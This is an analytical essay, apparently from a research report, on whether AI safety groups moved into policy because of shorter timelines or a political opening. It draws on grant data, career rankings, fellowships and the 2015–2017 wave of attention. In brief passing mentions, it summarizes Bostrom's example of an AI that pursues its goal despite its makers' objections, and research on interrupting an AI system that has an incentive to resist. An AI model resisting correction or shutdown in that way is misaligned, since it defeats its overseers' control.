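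The published totals left about 300 non-technical posts that are hard to explain by shorter timelines alone. The true number is probably much smaller, because some of the posts already existed in 2022 but nobody had counted them. Some of the others are in government. Of the 195 non-technical posts at bodies founded since the start of 2023, 85 are in the British and American AI safety institutes and the European AI Office. Governments created those jobs, so they are part of the political opening, although people from safety organizations may have filled some of them.

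### New organizations by year

Founding dates avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on estimates of a group's past size. The table counts the organizations and research groups on the 2025 lists. It leaves out one duplicate and MIRI, which the author entered a second time under 2024, when it changed its main work.

| Year founded | Technical | Non-technical | Non-technical share |
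|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 2022 | 14 | 4 | 22% |
| 2023 | 10 | 7 | 41% |
| 2024 | 15 | 10 | 40% |
| 2025, to September | 5 | 2 | 29% |

The number of new technical groups jumped in 2022, when forecasters were shortening their timelines and FTX money was plentiful. The number of new policy and advocacy groups rose mostly in 2023 and 2024. Even if setting up an organization takes six months, a founder who decided to act in the summer of 2022 would have launched one by early 2023, so the groups founded in 2024 are hard to attribute to the 2022 change in forecasts. A delayed response to the political opening, or a response to GPT-4, explains them better.

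These numbers are small, and the lists overrepresent groups that survived. They omit the Center for AI Policy and the Campaign for AI Safety, both founded in 2023, which would raise that year's non-technical total to nine. The Center for AI Safety, Epoch AI and Britain's AI Safety Institute appear in both columns because they do both technical and non-technical work. Governments founded at least three of the non-technical bodies. Removing those three government bodies and adding the two missing groups gives seven for 2023 and nine for 2024, still well above the four for 2022.

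### Open Philanthropy's grants by year

Grant totals should be more exact than headcounts, since Open Philanthropy publishes the amounts. But nobody has published a consistent breakdown of grants into policy and technical work for the whole period, so the next table combines several partial breakdowns. The policy figures come from a 2026 reconstruction of the field's history that relies mainly on Open Philanthropy's yearly totals.

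| Year | Policy grants ($ million) | Technical safety grants ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | No yearly total, but $55 million to CSET over five years | No comparable total |
| 2020 | 1.5 | No comparable total |
| 2021 | 3.6 | 81.7 |
| 2022 | 10.3 | 62.1, without evaluations |
| 2023 | 18.4 | 24.6, or 43.4 without evaluations in another count |
| 2024 | No comparable total | 28 in the public database, 46 by the funder's later count |
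| 2025 | No comparable total | 157 by the funder's count |

Policy grants nearly tripled between 2021 and 2022, before the political opening, and then rose by about 80 percent in 2023. The 2023 increase was slightly larger in dollars, at about $8 million compared with $7 million. The growth in 2022 suggests that ChatGPT did not start the increase, and it agrees with Muehlhauser's recollection that the work was already accumulating that year.

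In the same reconstruction, policy money rises 46-fold between 2018 and 2023, but the multiple is that large because the starting amount was only $0.4 million. The reconstruction also apparently leaves out the CSET grant, which was three times as large as all the policy grants of 2023 combined. Spread over its five years, the grant adds $11 million a year. With it included, policy spending doubles from $14.6 million in 2021 to $29.4 million in 2023, whereas the published figures show a fivefold rise.

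CSET is an extreme case of a general problem. Open Philanthropy often makes large grants for several years and records the whole amount in the first. For example, it recorded $11 million in 2021 for a center at Berkeley that will spend the money over five years. According to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, Open Philanthropy's average AI safety grant is $1.67 million, but the median is about $257,000. A few large grants therefore determine each year's total, and changing the date of one from December to January could look like a change of strategy.

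The reconstruction also finds that money for governance "ran ahead of its publications", meaning that governance has more grant money per research preprint than the field's average. Policy staff produce briefings, consultation responses and draft laws, few of which appear as preprints, so this result would be likely whenever the money arrived. It doesn't show that donors paid for policy work before scholars took up the subject.

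Extending the earlier trend is another way to look for an effect of ChatGPT. In July 2022, *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* fitted a straight line to the funder's yearly AI grants from 2015 to 2021, which had grown by about $9 million a year. The line implies about $82 million for 2023 and $105 million for 2025. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts the actual 2023 figure at about $46 million, and even the highest figures in the table total only about $62 million, excluding evaluations. By 2025, technical grants alone were well above the line.

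Open Philanthropy's total AI grants seem to have fallen short of their earlier trend in the year when political interest was greatest. The trend line is rough, because it is based on seven very uneven yearly totals and explains only about 40 percent of their variation. Still, funding didn't increase sharply as soon as ministers became interested, which fits Berger's description of 2023 as a year of expanding staff more than funding.

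Open Philanthropy's plans changed faster than its grants. In job advertisements in late 2023, it wrote that its governance program aimed to give away more than $100 million a year, over five times the 2023 policy total in the table. It also wanted someone in Washington to lead grantmaking for American policy advocacy and direct $10 million to $30 million in the first year. The work might include hiring lobbyists and coordinating media campaigns. Open Philanthropy called this "a nascent field" and didn't expect applicants to have many years of experience in it.

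Advocacy was a different kind of work from the research and training of 2019 to 2022. Policy work in general began growing before ChatGPT, but Open Philanthropy planned a large advocacy program only after politicians had become interested. This is roughly the order the political-opening explanation predicts.

### What the fall in technical grants means

Open Philanthropy's technical grants fell while its policy grants rose, which might suggest that it was moving money from research to policy. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* found that technical grants other than those for evaluations (tests of what AI models can do) fell 83 percent, from $62.1 million in 2022 to a projected $10.8 million in 2024. The analyst classified most grants by their names alone and expected some errors.

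Staffing is another possible explanation, because a funder without enough people to assess research proposals will fund less research, regardless of its views on timelines or politics. The two people who first led Open Philanthropy's technical grantmaking had left, and Ajeya Cotra switched to it from research only in late 2022. In the October 2023 session, Open Philanthropy said that it had struggled to find technical people who wanted to make grants instead of doing research themselves.

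The line between technical and policy grants had also become less clear. In 2024, 68 percent of the technical money went to evaluations and benchmarks. Governments had become interested in such tests, and officials can use the results to judge whether a model is dangerous, though testing doesn't make the model safer. A member of the technical team had said in 2023 that well over half the value of that year's projects would come from providing evidence of dangerous capabilities and demonstrating misalignment. The team also sometimes chose technical research because it might help with policy goals. Some grants counted as technical may therefore have been part of the move into policy.

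Recent totals are also incomplete. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) reports that Open Philanthropy publishes some grants late and never publishes others. One reader of the analysis thought the database might be missing as much as half of the funder's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. The later count of technical grants in 2024 was $46 million, compared with $28 million in the database, which suggests that the fall was less steep than it first appeared.

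### New policy grants after interest fell

Open Philanthropy kept making new policy grants after governments became less receptive. It lists two grants to GovAI in November 2024, worth $1 million together, and two more in February 2025, worth about $3.4 million. After July 2024 it also gave $6 million to the RAND Corporation, a large American research institute, to spend as its president, Jason Matheny, chose. Matheny, formerly of CSET, gave the money to RAND's center for technology and security policy.

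One page of Open Philanthropy's list of AI grants from about early 2025 includes 24 grants with published amounts, totaling about $28 million. About half of the money was for policy, judging by the grants' titles and recipients. The largest policy grant was $5.4 million for an AI governance initiative at Oxford, and two groups received a combined $2.9 million for advocacy on global catastrophic risks.

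Grants take months to arrange, so those from February 2025 probably reflect decisions made in late 2024, when, by Berger's account, political appetite had already weakened. They fit the opportunity explanation if funders were preparing for the next opening, but not a simpler version in which policy funding stops when politicians lose interest. Most of the money went to research institutes that could prepare proposals for that opening. Some also went to subjects that still interested policymakers in Washington, including $240,597 to the Institute for Security and Technology for work on export controls for AI chips.

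## Career advice and policy fellowships

80,000 Hours was steering people toward AI policy more than five years before ChatGPT. In June 2017, it had just launched its first guide to such careers (Wiblin, 2017, *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*). In that guide, *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, Miles Brundage, who worked on AI policy at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, called the subject "just as important" as technical safety research and relatively more neglected. He estimated that less than 10 percent of work on AI policy dealt with the highly capable systems that might exist in the future.

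Brundage thought the work was urgent because governments could take a long time to carry out solutions, because some questions were easier to settle before people had fixed their positions, and because nobody could rule out sudden advances. Someone who thought AGI was probably forty years away could accept all three reasons. He advised people with research experience to study policy questions rather than campaign, since there were few good proposals to campaign for. He advised those who went into government to seek steadily more senior posts and take advantage of changes in the political climate. He was preparing people for what Kingdon called a policy window, without knowing when it would open.

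In a guide to American AI policy from about 2019, 80,000 Hours argued that a significant number of people should build expertise in the subject. Its staff had consulted three senior government officials, three congressional staffers and several others.

| Date | How 80,000 Hours ranked policy against technical safety research |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | Equally important, and more neglected |
| Until August 2024 | Second, behind technical research |
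| August 2024 | First, with technical research second |
| September 2025 | Still first |
| 2026 | Several separate policy careers, some with higher priority than technical research |

80,000 Hours updated its guide to American AI policy in July 2023, according to its *Topic archive*, but kept technical research in first place for another year. If the ranking had simply followed political interest, policy should have moved up in 2023. The first reason that *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024) gives for the change is that many experts had become excited about "technical AI governance", which means using technical skills to shape policy. This reason is about the promise of the work rather than timelines, though it may owe something to the political opening, since the new AI Safety Institutes needed people with such skills.

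By 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Top career paths* listed more than twenty careers and marked six as a "key bottleneck". Technical governance and American electoral politics were among the six, but technical safety research, AI safety advocacy and policy jobs in the US government were not. *AI policy in the US government* says that many of these government jobs are open only to supporters of the party in power, and that the risk of accidentally doing harm is higher than in most other governance careers. The priority given to elections suggests that 80,000 Hours no longer thought people should wait for politicians to become receptive.

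### The decision to focus on AGI

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. Its article *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* explicitly cites shorter timelines. The organization thought AI companies might plausibly develop AGI by 2030, "much sooner than most of us would have predicted five years ago".

80,000 Hours also wrote of a "window of opportunity" to influence AGI before laws and norms were in place. This window would close once governments acted, unlike Kingdon's policy window, which closes when they lose interest. The announcement came only weeks after the Paris summit, when governments were losing interest in AI safety, so 80,000 Hours is very unlikely to have been responding to politicians becoming more receptive.

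The decision changed how much 80,000 Hours worked on AI. The organization had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, and policy was already its top career. Now it would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI and be more selective about listing jobs in other fields. Shorter timelines therefore explain much of the concentration on AI, but 80,000 Hours had ranked policy above research seven months earlier, for a different stated reason.

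### A fellowship planned in 2021

Open Philanthropy also began training people for government before ChatGPT. In 2021 it invited applications for a new Technology Policy Fellowship, due 15 September. Fellows would get training, help finding a host office in Washington, and a salary for 6 to 24 months. According to Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*, Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for the first group in January 2022, or about $191,000 per fellow, including grants to some host organizations and other costs.

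Open Philanthropy named 15 fellows who started that summer, ten working on AI and five on biosecurity. Of the 15, ten went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to the Senate. One of the two Senate fellows joined the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, where the work included supporting the Senate's AI caucus. Heinrich was one of three senators leading Schumer's work on AI legislation in autumn 2023, and his office had a trained AI fellow at that point because the program had been planned two years earlier.

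Remco Zwetsloot, who ran the fellowship, traced the idea to 2019, when he was recruiting staff for CSET, the Georgetown think tank. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled that many candidates knew the technology well but had no policy experience, which made them risky to hire. Very few programs offered that experience. He was trying to solve a shortage of trained people, and he started before either forecasts or politics had changed much.

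In 2022 Zwetsloot co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, to take over the fellowship. Open Philanthropy gave it launch grants, and Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* page now has a notice that the original program has ended.

### Candidates, places and host offices

Horizon's best-documented numbers are counts of fellows, which depend on how many places Horizon can pay for. They don't measure whether more people wanted policy careers, which a jump in applications would show, or whether there was political demand, which a jump in requests from government offices would show.

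Horizon's first two groups had 15 and 20 fellows. Recruitment for the second had apparently begun by August 2022, so ChatGPT probably had little to do with the increase. By summer 2026 Horizon had more than 100 fellows and alumni, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). If that number is close to the total, the three groups from 2024 to 2026 averaged about 22 fellows each, barely more than the 2023 group. Money doesn't seem to have been the main limit on growth, at least at first. Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, about four times the cost of the first group, although some of it may have been for later years.

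The placement rate also cannot show whether there was a political opening. Every fellow in the first two groups found a host, so the rate was already 100 percent and could not rise after ChatGPT. The 15 placements in 2022 show, however, that hosts in Washington already wanted technical staff. Zwetsloot said that a single round had made clear there was real demand from policy organizations and a real supply of candidates.

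This demand is also easy to overestimate, because host offices get a full-time expert without paying a salary. An office with no interest in AI legislation might still accept a free AI specialist. Binghamton University reports that most fellows now receive several offers, which is better evidence that offices compete for them, but there is no comparable figure for 2022.

Some of the clearest evidence of new political demand comes from outside the AI safety field. In 2023 the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a scientific society that has long run policy fellowships, recruited a "rapid response" group of AI experts for Congress and told applicants that Congress needed their expertise immediately.

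Horizon raised the base salary of an ordinary fellow from $105,000 in 2023 to $130,000 for the 2027 group. Zwetsloot had said in 2023 that he didn't want to pay so much that he attracted people who would later refuse a government salary. He may have had to compete harder with AI companies for candidates, which would mean that suitable ones were scarce even if applications had increased.

When Horizon had placed more than 50 people, Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* found that everyone who had finished the fellowship was still in policy or public service. The later figure is over 90 percent, and alumni work at the State Department and the Department of War, among other places. Many might have entered government anyway, since they had chosen to apply. All the fellows Founders Pledge interviewed felt that Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision, but the evaluators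 thought it was too early to be confident about the effect on careers.

GovAI trains researchers as well as future officials. Open Philanthropy gave it a grant in December 2021, then $3 million in May 2023 for general support, which covered its research and its work to bring people into the field. GovAI's annual report for 2025 described its largest-ever group of year-long visitors and a relaunched course on American AI policy. That year its alumni went to organizations including Google DeepMind, the US Senate and Britain's AI Security Institute. GovAI was expanding its training after governments had become less receptive, though some were still hiring its alumni. For 2026 it planned a larger presence in Washington and more support for careers outside research and policy.

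BlueDot Impact teaches an online course in AI governance, and the Talos Network prepares people for policy jobs in Europe. An online course doesn't need a host office for each student, so its enrollment measures candidates' interest but provides almost no evidence of governments' interest.

### Politico's investigation

Politico's investigation of the Horizon fellows, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), reported on 13 October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators closest to Schumer on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licenses for companies that develop advanced AI and whose fellow had come directly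 from OpenAI.

A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay fellows' salaries. But Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. He said the AI industry was in effect placing its own staff in Congress to write laws about itself, which he called a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board. David Skaggs, a former board chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

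Other critics cared more about the effect on legislation. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that attention to extinction risk would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. She also expected licensing to entrench the few companies that could afford to comply.

Zwetsloot replied that the program was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said the funder had played no active part in selecting, training or placing fellows, even before Horizon became independent. He argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than smaller companies. Both men pointed out that other organizations also paid for technology fellows in Congress.

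The reply about screening fits Horizon in 2023 better than the original program. When Open Philanthropy first recruited fellows in 2021, it told applicants it would look for sufficient agreement with its longtermist priorities. Bordelon also found a document from August 2022 that said the program would consider people who shared its interest in catastrophic risks. It also said the program valued "ideological diversity", and the first group had some. One fellow had organized for Data for Black Lives, which in September 2023 helped hold a briefing in Congress on the harm that existing AI does to civil rights.

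Stretton's charge is more convincing as a complaint about policy influence than about profit. AI companies didn't run the fellowship, and Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into his philanthropy. But Open Philanthropy had policy aims, and Muehlhauser had publicly suggested licensing that April. Zwetsloot didn't answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

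A few days later, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in *Fortune* that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". The placements were public, since Horizon listed fellows on its website, but someone meeting a fellow in a senator's office might not have known who paid the fellow's salary.

The investigation also casts some doubt on Akash's impression that hardly anyone in AI governance had talked to congressional staff. In April 2023, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott wrote in an email that he had shared a detailed licensing proposal with about 40 staffers from both parties. That was before the Senate hearing in May and most of Akash's meetings.

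According to Bordelon, supporters and critics agreed that the network had grown largely because so few staff in Washington understood technology. This favors the opportunity explanation, although the shortage existed before ChatGPT, which made a senator's AI adviser more important.

Horizon kept its access despite the bad publicity. By 2025 it had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The newspaper repeated Stretton's criticism and noted that two fellows had worked on export controls, which many effective altruists support. Horizon again replied that it took no policy positions and that host offices decided what fellows did. A person close to the institute said some fellows were skeptical of both export controls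 and effective altruism.

### Careers that take ten years to pay off

People who expect transformative AI within a few years should be wary of a career that takes ten years to become influential. How much they should discount such a career depends on their timeline, if a policy career is useful only when it becomes influential before AI arrives. If the chance of arrival is the same every year and the median time until arrival is *m* years, the probability that AI has not arrived by the time a career becomes influential, after *t* years, is 2 to the power of −*t*/*m*.

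| Median timeline | AI has not arrived after 1 year | AI has not arrived after 10 years | How much more useful the ten-year career must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 98% | 79% | 1.2 times |
| 10 years | 93% | 50% | 1.9 times |
| 5 years | 87% | 25% | 3.5 times |

The last column compares a career that takes ten years to become useful with a job that is useful after one. If the median timeline is 30 years, the slower career is the better choice as long as it leads to a position at least a quarter more useful. If the median is 5 years, that position has to be three and a half times as useful. A senior official may well be that much more useful than a junior aide.

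Open Philanthropy's decision to start a fellowship in 2021 looks sensible under long timelines. Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was then about 2050, which would give a fellow starting in 2022 nearly three decades to rise through government. Zwetsloot expected many of the benefits to be "more nebulous and long-term". The fellowship is therefore weak evidence that Open Philanthropy thought time was short, although it is good evidence that the organization wanted influence in Washington before politicians took an interest in catastrophic risk.

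Fellows can be useful much sooner than this, as Heinrich's office found. The calculation also assumes that a career loses all its value when transformative AI arrives. If officials matter most during the transition, someone who is still junior then will have some influence, though less than they hoped for. Technical research has the same problem, because a doctorate can take five years or more. Short timelines favor people already trained in either field over people who would have to start from the beginning.

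80,000 Hours has had trouble fitting its career advice to its AGI forecast. When it announced its focus on AGI, it suggested that readers consider aiming for results sooner, but in September 2025 it was still telling them that most of its recommended careers required years of building skills and experience. In an interview recorded in May 2026, Benjamin Todd tried to reconcile the two with three scenarios, ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. According to Qureshi's (2026) summary, Todd argued that not everyone has to bet on the shortest timeline, and that a new graduate should time a career differently from a senior official who already has influence.

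Horizon's standard program is slow by the shortest of these timelines. Someone who applied in August 2026 would begin part-time training in January 2027, start work that summer and finish in 2028 or 2029. In their November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. But in 2026 Horizon added a level for people with 12 or more years of experience and offered an AI Rapid Response Fellowship that places experienced professionals in federal offices as soon as possible. Both would suit an organization that thought time was short, but also agencies that wanted senior AI advisers at once. In its announcement, Binghamton University mentions only that AI and biotechnology are rapidly changing many fields and that the government needs people who understand them.

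## The burst of elite attention in 2015–2017

Powerful people had taken an interest in the dangers of AI once before, between 2015 and 2017. Prominent scientists signed an open letter, Elon Musk gave $10 million, and the White House asked for advice. At the time, most experts thought human-level AI was decades away. If attention were enough to move safety organizations into policy, they should have moved then, but they mostly asked for research instead.

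### Puerto Rico and Musk's $10 million

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, prompted much of this interest with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that AI might go quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and that a very capable system with a badly chosen goal could wipe out humanity. In one of his examples, an AI that manages a factory is given the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and starts by converting the Earth into paperclips. It may understand that its makers would object, but it pursues the goal anyway.

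In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, then a volunteer organization, held a conference on AI safety in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The program in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Musk, Bostrom and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind among the speakers, but no serving politician. The session on law covered questions such as who should pay when a self-driving car crashes.

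The conference led to an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which recommended more research on making AI systems do what people want. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, eight years before they signed the extinction statement. The letter contains no mention of extinction and no requests to governments, so people could sign it without thinking that advanced AI was especially dangerous.

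Musk announced his gift within two weeks of the conference. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, quotes him agreeing with the leading researchers who thought AI safety was important. Most of the money was for technical research and the rest for economics, law, ethics and policy, according to CSER (2015), a Cambridge center that studies extinction risks.

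That July the institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* puts the first round at about $7 million. About a fifth of that, $1.5 million, was for Bostrom to set up a center that would research AI strategy and policy but not lobby. Another $450,000 or so was for conferences and training. That left roughly $5 million for research projects, most of them technical, though one studied legal liability for autonomous systems and another human control of weapons.

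Musk soon turned much of his attention to OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit research company. Its funders committed $1 billion, a hundred times his gift to the Future of Life Institute. Worries about AI in this period led funders to commit far more money to building it than to studying its risks.

### How Open Philanthropy chose AI risk

In March 2015 Open Philanthropy ranked biosecurity first among the catastrophic risks it might work on. It called the Puerto Rico conference "a major update" in favor of working on AI, because many experts evidently saw real risks that researchers could start preparing for, but it wasn't sure how much would be left to fund after Musk's gift.

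Applicants had asked the Future of Life Institute for nearly $100 million, but the first round had only $6 million of Musk's money. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. The field was small. In *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, disclosed that it now employed MIRI's former executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, and that his successor at MIRI shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. By September 2015, AI risk had become one of Open Philanthropy's top priorities, according to GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (2015).

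In May 2016, Karnofsky explained the choice in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He estimated at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would support an estimate at least that high, and highly confident that it would support at least 1 percent.

Karnofsky relied mainly on long discussions with three young researchers, two of whom later helped found Anthropic. They had been listing the kinds of reasoning that AI still couldn't do. It wasn't clear that the list was very long, or that anything on it would take decades of trial and error. Recent results also impressed him. In an image-recognition contest, the best system's error rate had fallen from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 3.6 percent in 2015, below a trained person's 5.1 percent. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo won four games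 out of five against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Karnofsky thought it debatable whether the win should have surprised anyone, given the investment and hardware behind it.

Most researchers expected human-level AI to take much longer than 20 years. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, the median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061. If the chance were equal every year, that median would imply about a 26 percent chance within 20 years, so Karnofsky's minimum of 10 percent was not radical. He also wrote that transformative AI was "quite plausibly more than 100 years away" and that his biggest reservation about the cause had been that work so far in advance might be futile.

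His own timeline had apparently shortened, though. He had once given significant weight to the argument that future AI would be too different from current systems for technical work to be useful. He changed his mind partly because he had come to see a real chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and he concluded that technical research was worth funding. Later in 2016, Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million to start Stuart Russell's research center at Berkeley, the grant covered in *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*.

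Karnofsky didn't want governments to regulate AI yet. He thought regulation would probably be "unhelpful or even counterproductive", since existing systems did a lot of good and posed few risks, and rules might drive research underground or abroad. He worried that the recent publicity had already made premature regulation a real danger, and that people with grants to study misuse would have an incentive to attract more publicity. He was interested in funding institutions that could judge when regulation made sense, even if they only argued against it for the foreseeable future.

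Open Philanthropy's staff had given another reason in 2015, on an earlier page with the same title, Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the policy options were poorly understood, so advocating regulation "would be premature". They guessed that technical research would, if anything, make regulation seem less necessary, and counted this in the research's favor.

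### What the White House heard

In 2016 the White House held public workshops on AI, including one on safety and control, and asked for written advice. It reported receiving 161 responses (White House, 2016). MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) includes excerpts from some of those about safety or the long term.

| Respondent | Main request or advice in the excerpt |
|---|---|
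| MIRI | Train AI researchers to search for ways their systems could fail, and start work on a theory of very intelligent machines |
| Future of Humanity Institute (Bostrom's institute at Oxford) | Research on four problems, such as how to interrupt an AI system that has an incentive to resist |
| OpenAI | Public money for research on AI that learns its users' values |
| AAAI, an association of AI researchers | Money for "AI Safety Engineering", and thought about limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings |
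| US Chamber of Commerce | Scrutiny of how people might misuse AI |
| Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank | No alarming talk from officials about speculative risks |

The White House had asked the organizations most worried about superintelligence what the government should do, and they recommended research. AAAI came closest to proposing a restriction, though it also told the White House that most AI researchers were skeptical about superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, which was calling for a pause by March 2023, had written earlier that the way to stay safe was "not to impede" technology but to speed up safety research. The Niskanen Center quoted this to support its case.

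The administration published its conclusions in October, in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). According to its cover letter, machines were "very unlikely" to match human intelligence across the board within 20 years. The council also concluded that worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy, because the best near-term policies were almost exactly the same whether or not the worries were justified.

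The White House and Open Philanthropy may not have disagreed much about dates. Someone could call Open Philanthropy's 10 percent chance very unlikely, and its forecast was for transformative AI, an easier standard to meet than the White House's broad human-level intelligence. Both favored research over regulation. MIRI called the result "very promising" because the council had recommended investing in research on AI's longer-term capabilities and how to manage their challenges.

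Around the same time, Barack Obama said in an interview with *Wired* that general AI was still a reasonably long way off, and that he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats. He thought it prudent to look for signs that general AI was approaching, and expected that "our kids, or our grandkids" would see it coming and work out what to do. In a passage that Boing Boing (2016) reproduced, he also said that the development of international norms for AI was "in its infancy".

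The council's report appeared less than four weeks before a presidential election, and Obama left office in January. Advocates had about eight months to use his administration's interest, from when it announced the workshops until he left.

### Asilomar and the governors

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held another conference, at Asilomar in California, and published 23 voluntary principles for AI. Under these, developers should not cut corners on safety to win a race, and there should be a healthy exchange between researchers and policymakers.

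That July, Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilization and that governments should regulate it before a disaster instead of afterwards. He didn't propose a bill, and suggested that government begin by learning more about the technology. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, was surprised that he wanted regulation before anyone knew exactly what they were dealing with. Musk was the field's best-known donor, but AI safety organizations don't seem to have followed up his request with a lobbying campaign.

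### Whether the comparison is fair

The simplest reading favors the timeline explanation. Attention rose while most timelines were long, and it brought research money and principles but little lobbying. Attention alone was not enough, and the missing factor could be shorter timelines. Karnofsky's essay supports this reading. He opposed regulation partly because he thought existing AI posed few risks, and that objection would weaken as dangerous systems came closer.

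The opportunity explanation depends on whether officials are willing to act, and the attention of 2015 came mostly from scientists, donors and journalists. *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) lists coverage of the open letter by the BBC, the *Financial Times* and more than a dozen other outlets. The White House did ask for advice, but decided that superintelligence should not be the main driver of policy. In 2023, by contrast, two senators announced a framework for AI legislation and a prime minister held a summit. In Kingdon's terms, the problem got attention in 2015 and 2016 but the political stream never joined it, so the episode is a poor test of how safety organizations behave when a policy window opens.

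The field was also tiny. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for all AI safety spending in 2017, roughly half of what Open Philanthropy alone gave to AI policy in 2023. MIRI raised about $1.2 million in 2014. This objection is weaker than it looks because a small organization can afford some lobbying, as Akash and PauseAI's volunteers later showed. MIRI could presumably have paid for one person in Washington in 2016.

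The lack of proposals is a better objection. When the Future of Life Institute invited applications for policy centers in 2015, one of its suggested questions was which AI policies were worth studying. Brundage still saw few good proposals to campaign for in 2017, and Muehlhauser had trouble identifying clearly useful policy goals as late as about 2021. Some of the ideas Muehlhauser listed in 2023, such as licenses and chip tracking, would have been hard to formulate in 2016 because they depended on thresholds of computing power. One of the most impressive AI systems at the time played Go, and people had much less reason to think that computing power was a good way to identify dangerous systems.

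The Future of Life Institute campaigned when it had a specific demand. Its *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) describes an open letter calling for a global ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which more than 20,000 people eventually signed. Governments were already discussing such weapons, and a ban was easy to explain. The volunteers who wanted research on advanced AI demanded this ban in the same year, so neither their numbers nor a general dislike of politics can explain why they didn't demand one on superintelligence. But the weapons were also much closer to existing technology than superintelligence was, so this example fits the timeline explanation too.

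Long timelines may explain why the field had no proposals, since few people will draft a licensing law for a technology they expect in 2061. But Muehlhauser was still unsure of his goals two years after Open Philanthropy's large grant to CSET, so wanting proposals was evidently not enough to produce them. Some of the delay was probably because the subject is difficult.

The early attention may also have led to policy work after a few years. The $1.5 million grant went to Bostrom at Oxford, where Brundage was working on AI policy by 2017 and where GovAI later began. *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017), a talk by Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI, treated the reactions of governments and other influential actors as a main category of risk, alongside AI systems that don't do what people want. This slower response is consistent with the opportunity explanation, as preparation,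 but a search only for lobbyists in 2016 would miss it.

The most important differences are that in 2016 officials had no intention of acting on superintelligence and nobody had a law for them to pass. Both had begun to change by 2023, as had timelines, so the earlier episode can't show which change brought the lobbyists. It is some evidence that publicity and famous supporters alone would not have been enough. It also shows that the field's largest funder once had political as well as technical reasons to stay out of lobbying, since in 2016 Karnofsky worried more that governments would act too soon than that they wouldn't listen.

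## What would justify leaving policy work

An organization that moved into policy because officials were willing to listen should scale down when they stop and return when they start again. One that moved because time was short should change its methods if it loses access to officials. It should give up policy only if forecasts lengthen enough for slower work to finish, or if too little time remains for any rule to take effect.

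Extending the earlier calculation shows when an organization should leave policy work. As before, *q* and *r* are the probabilities that a policy campaign and a research program succeed, here assuming that each has enough time. The resulting law takes effect after *L* years, and the research needs *D* years. With a median timeline of *m* years, the chance that transformative AI has not arrived after *t* years is again 2 to the power of −*t*/*m*. The value of policy divided by the value of research is then *q*/*r* times 2 to the power of (*D* − *L*)/*m*. The organization should stay in policy as long as this ratio is above 1.

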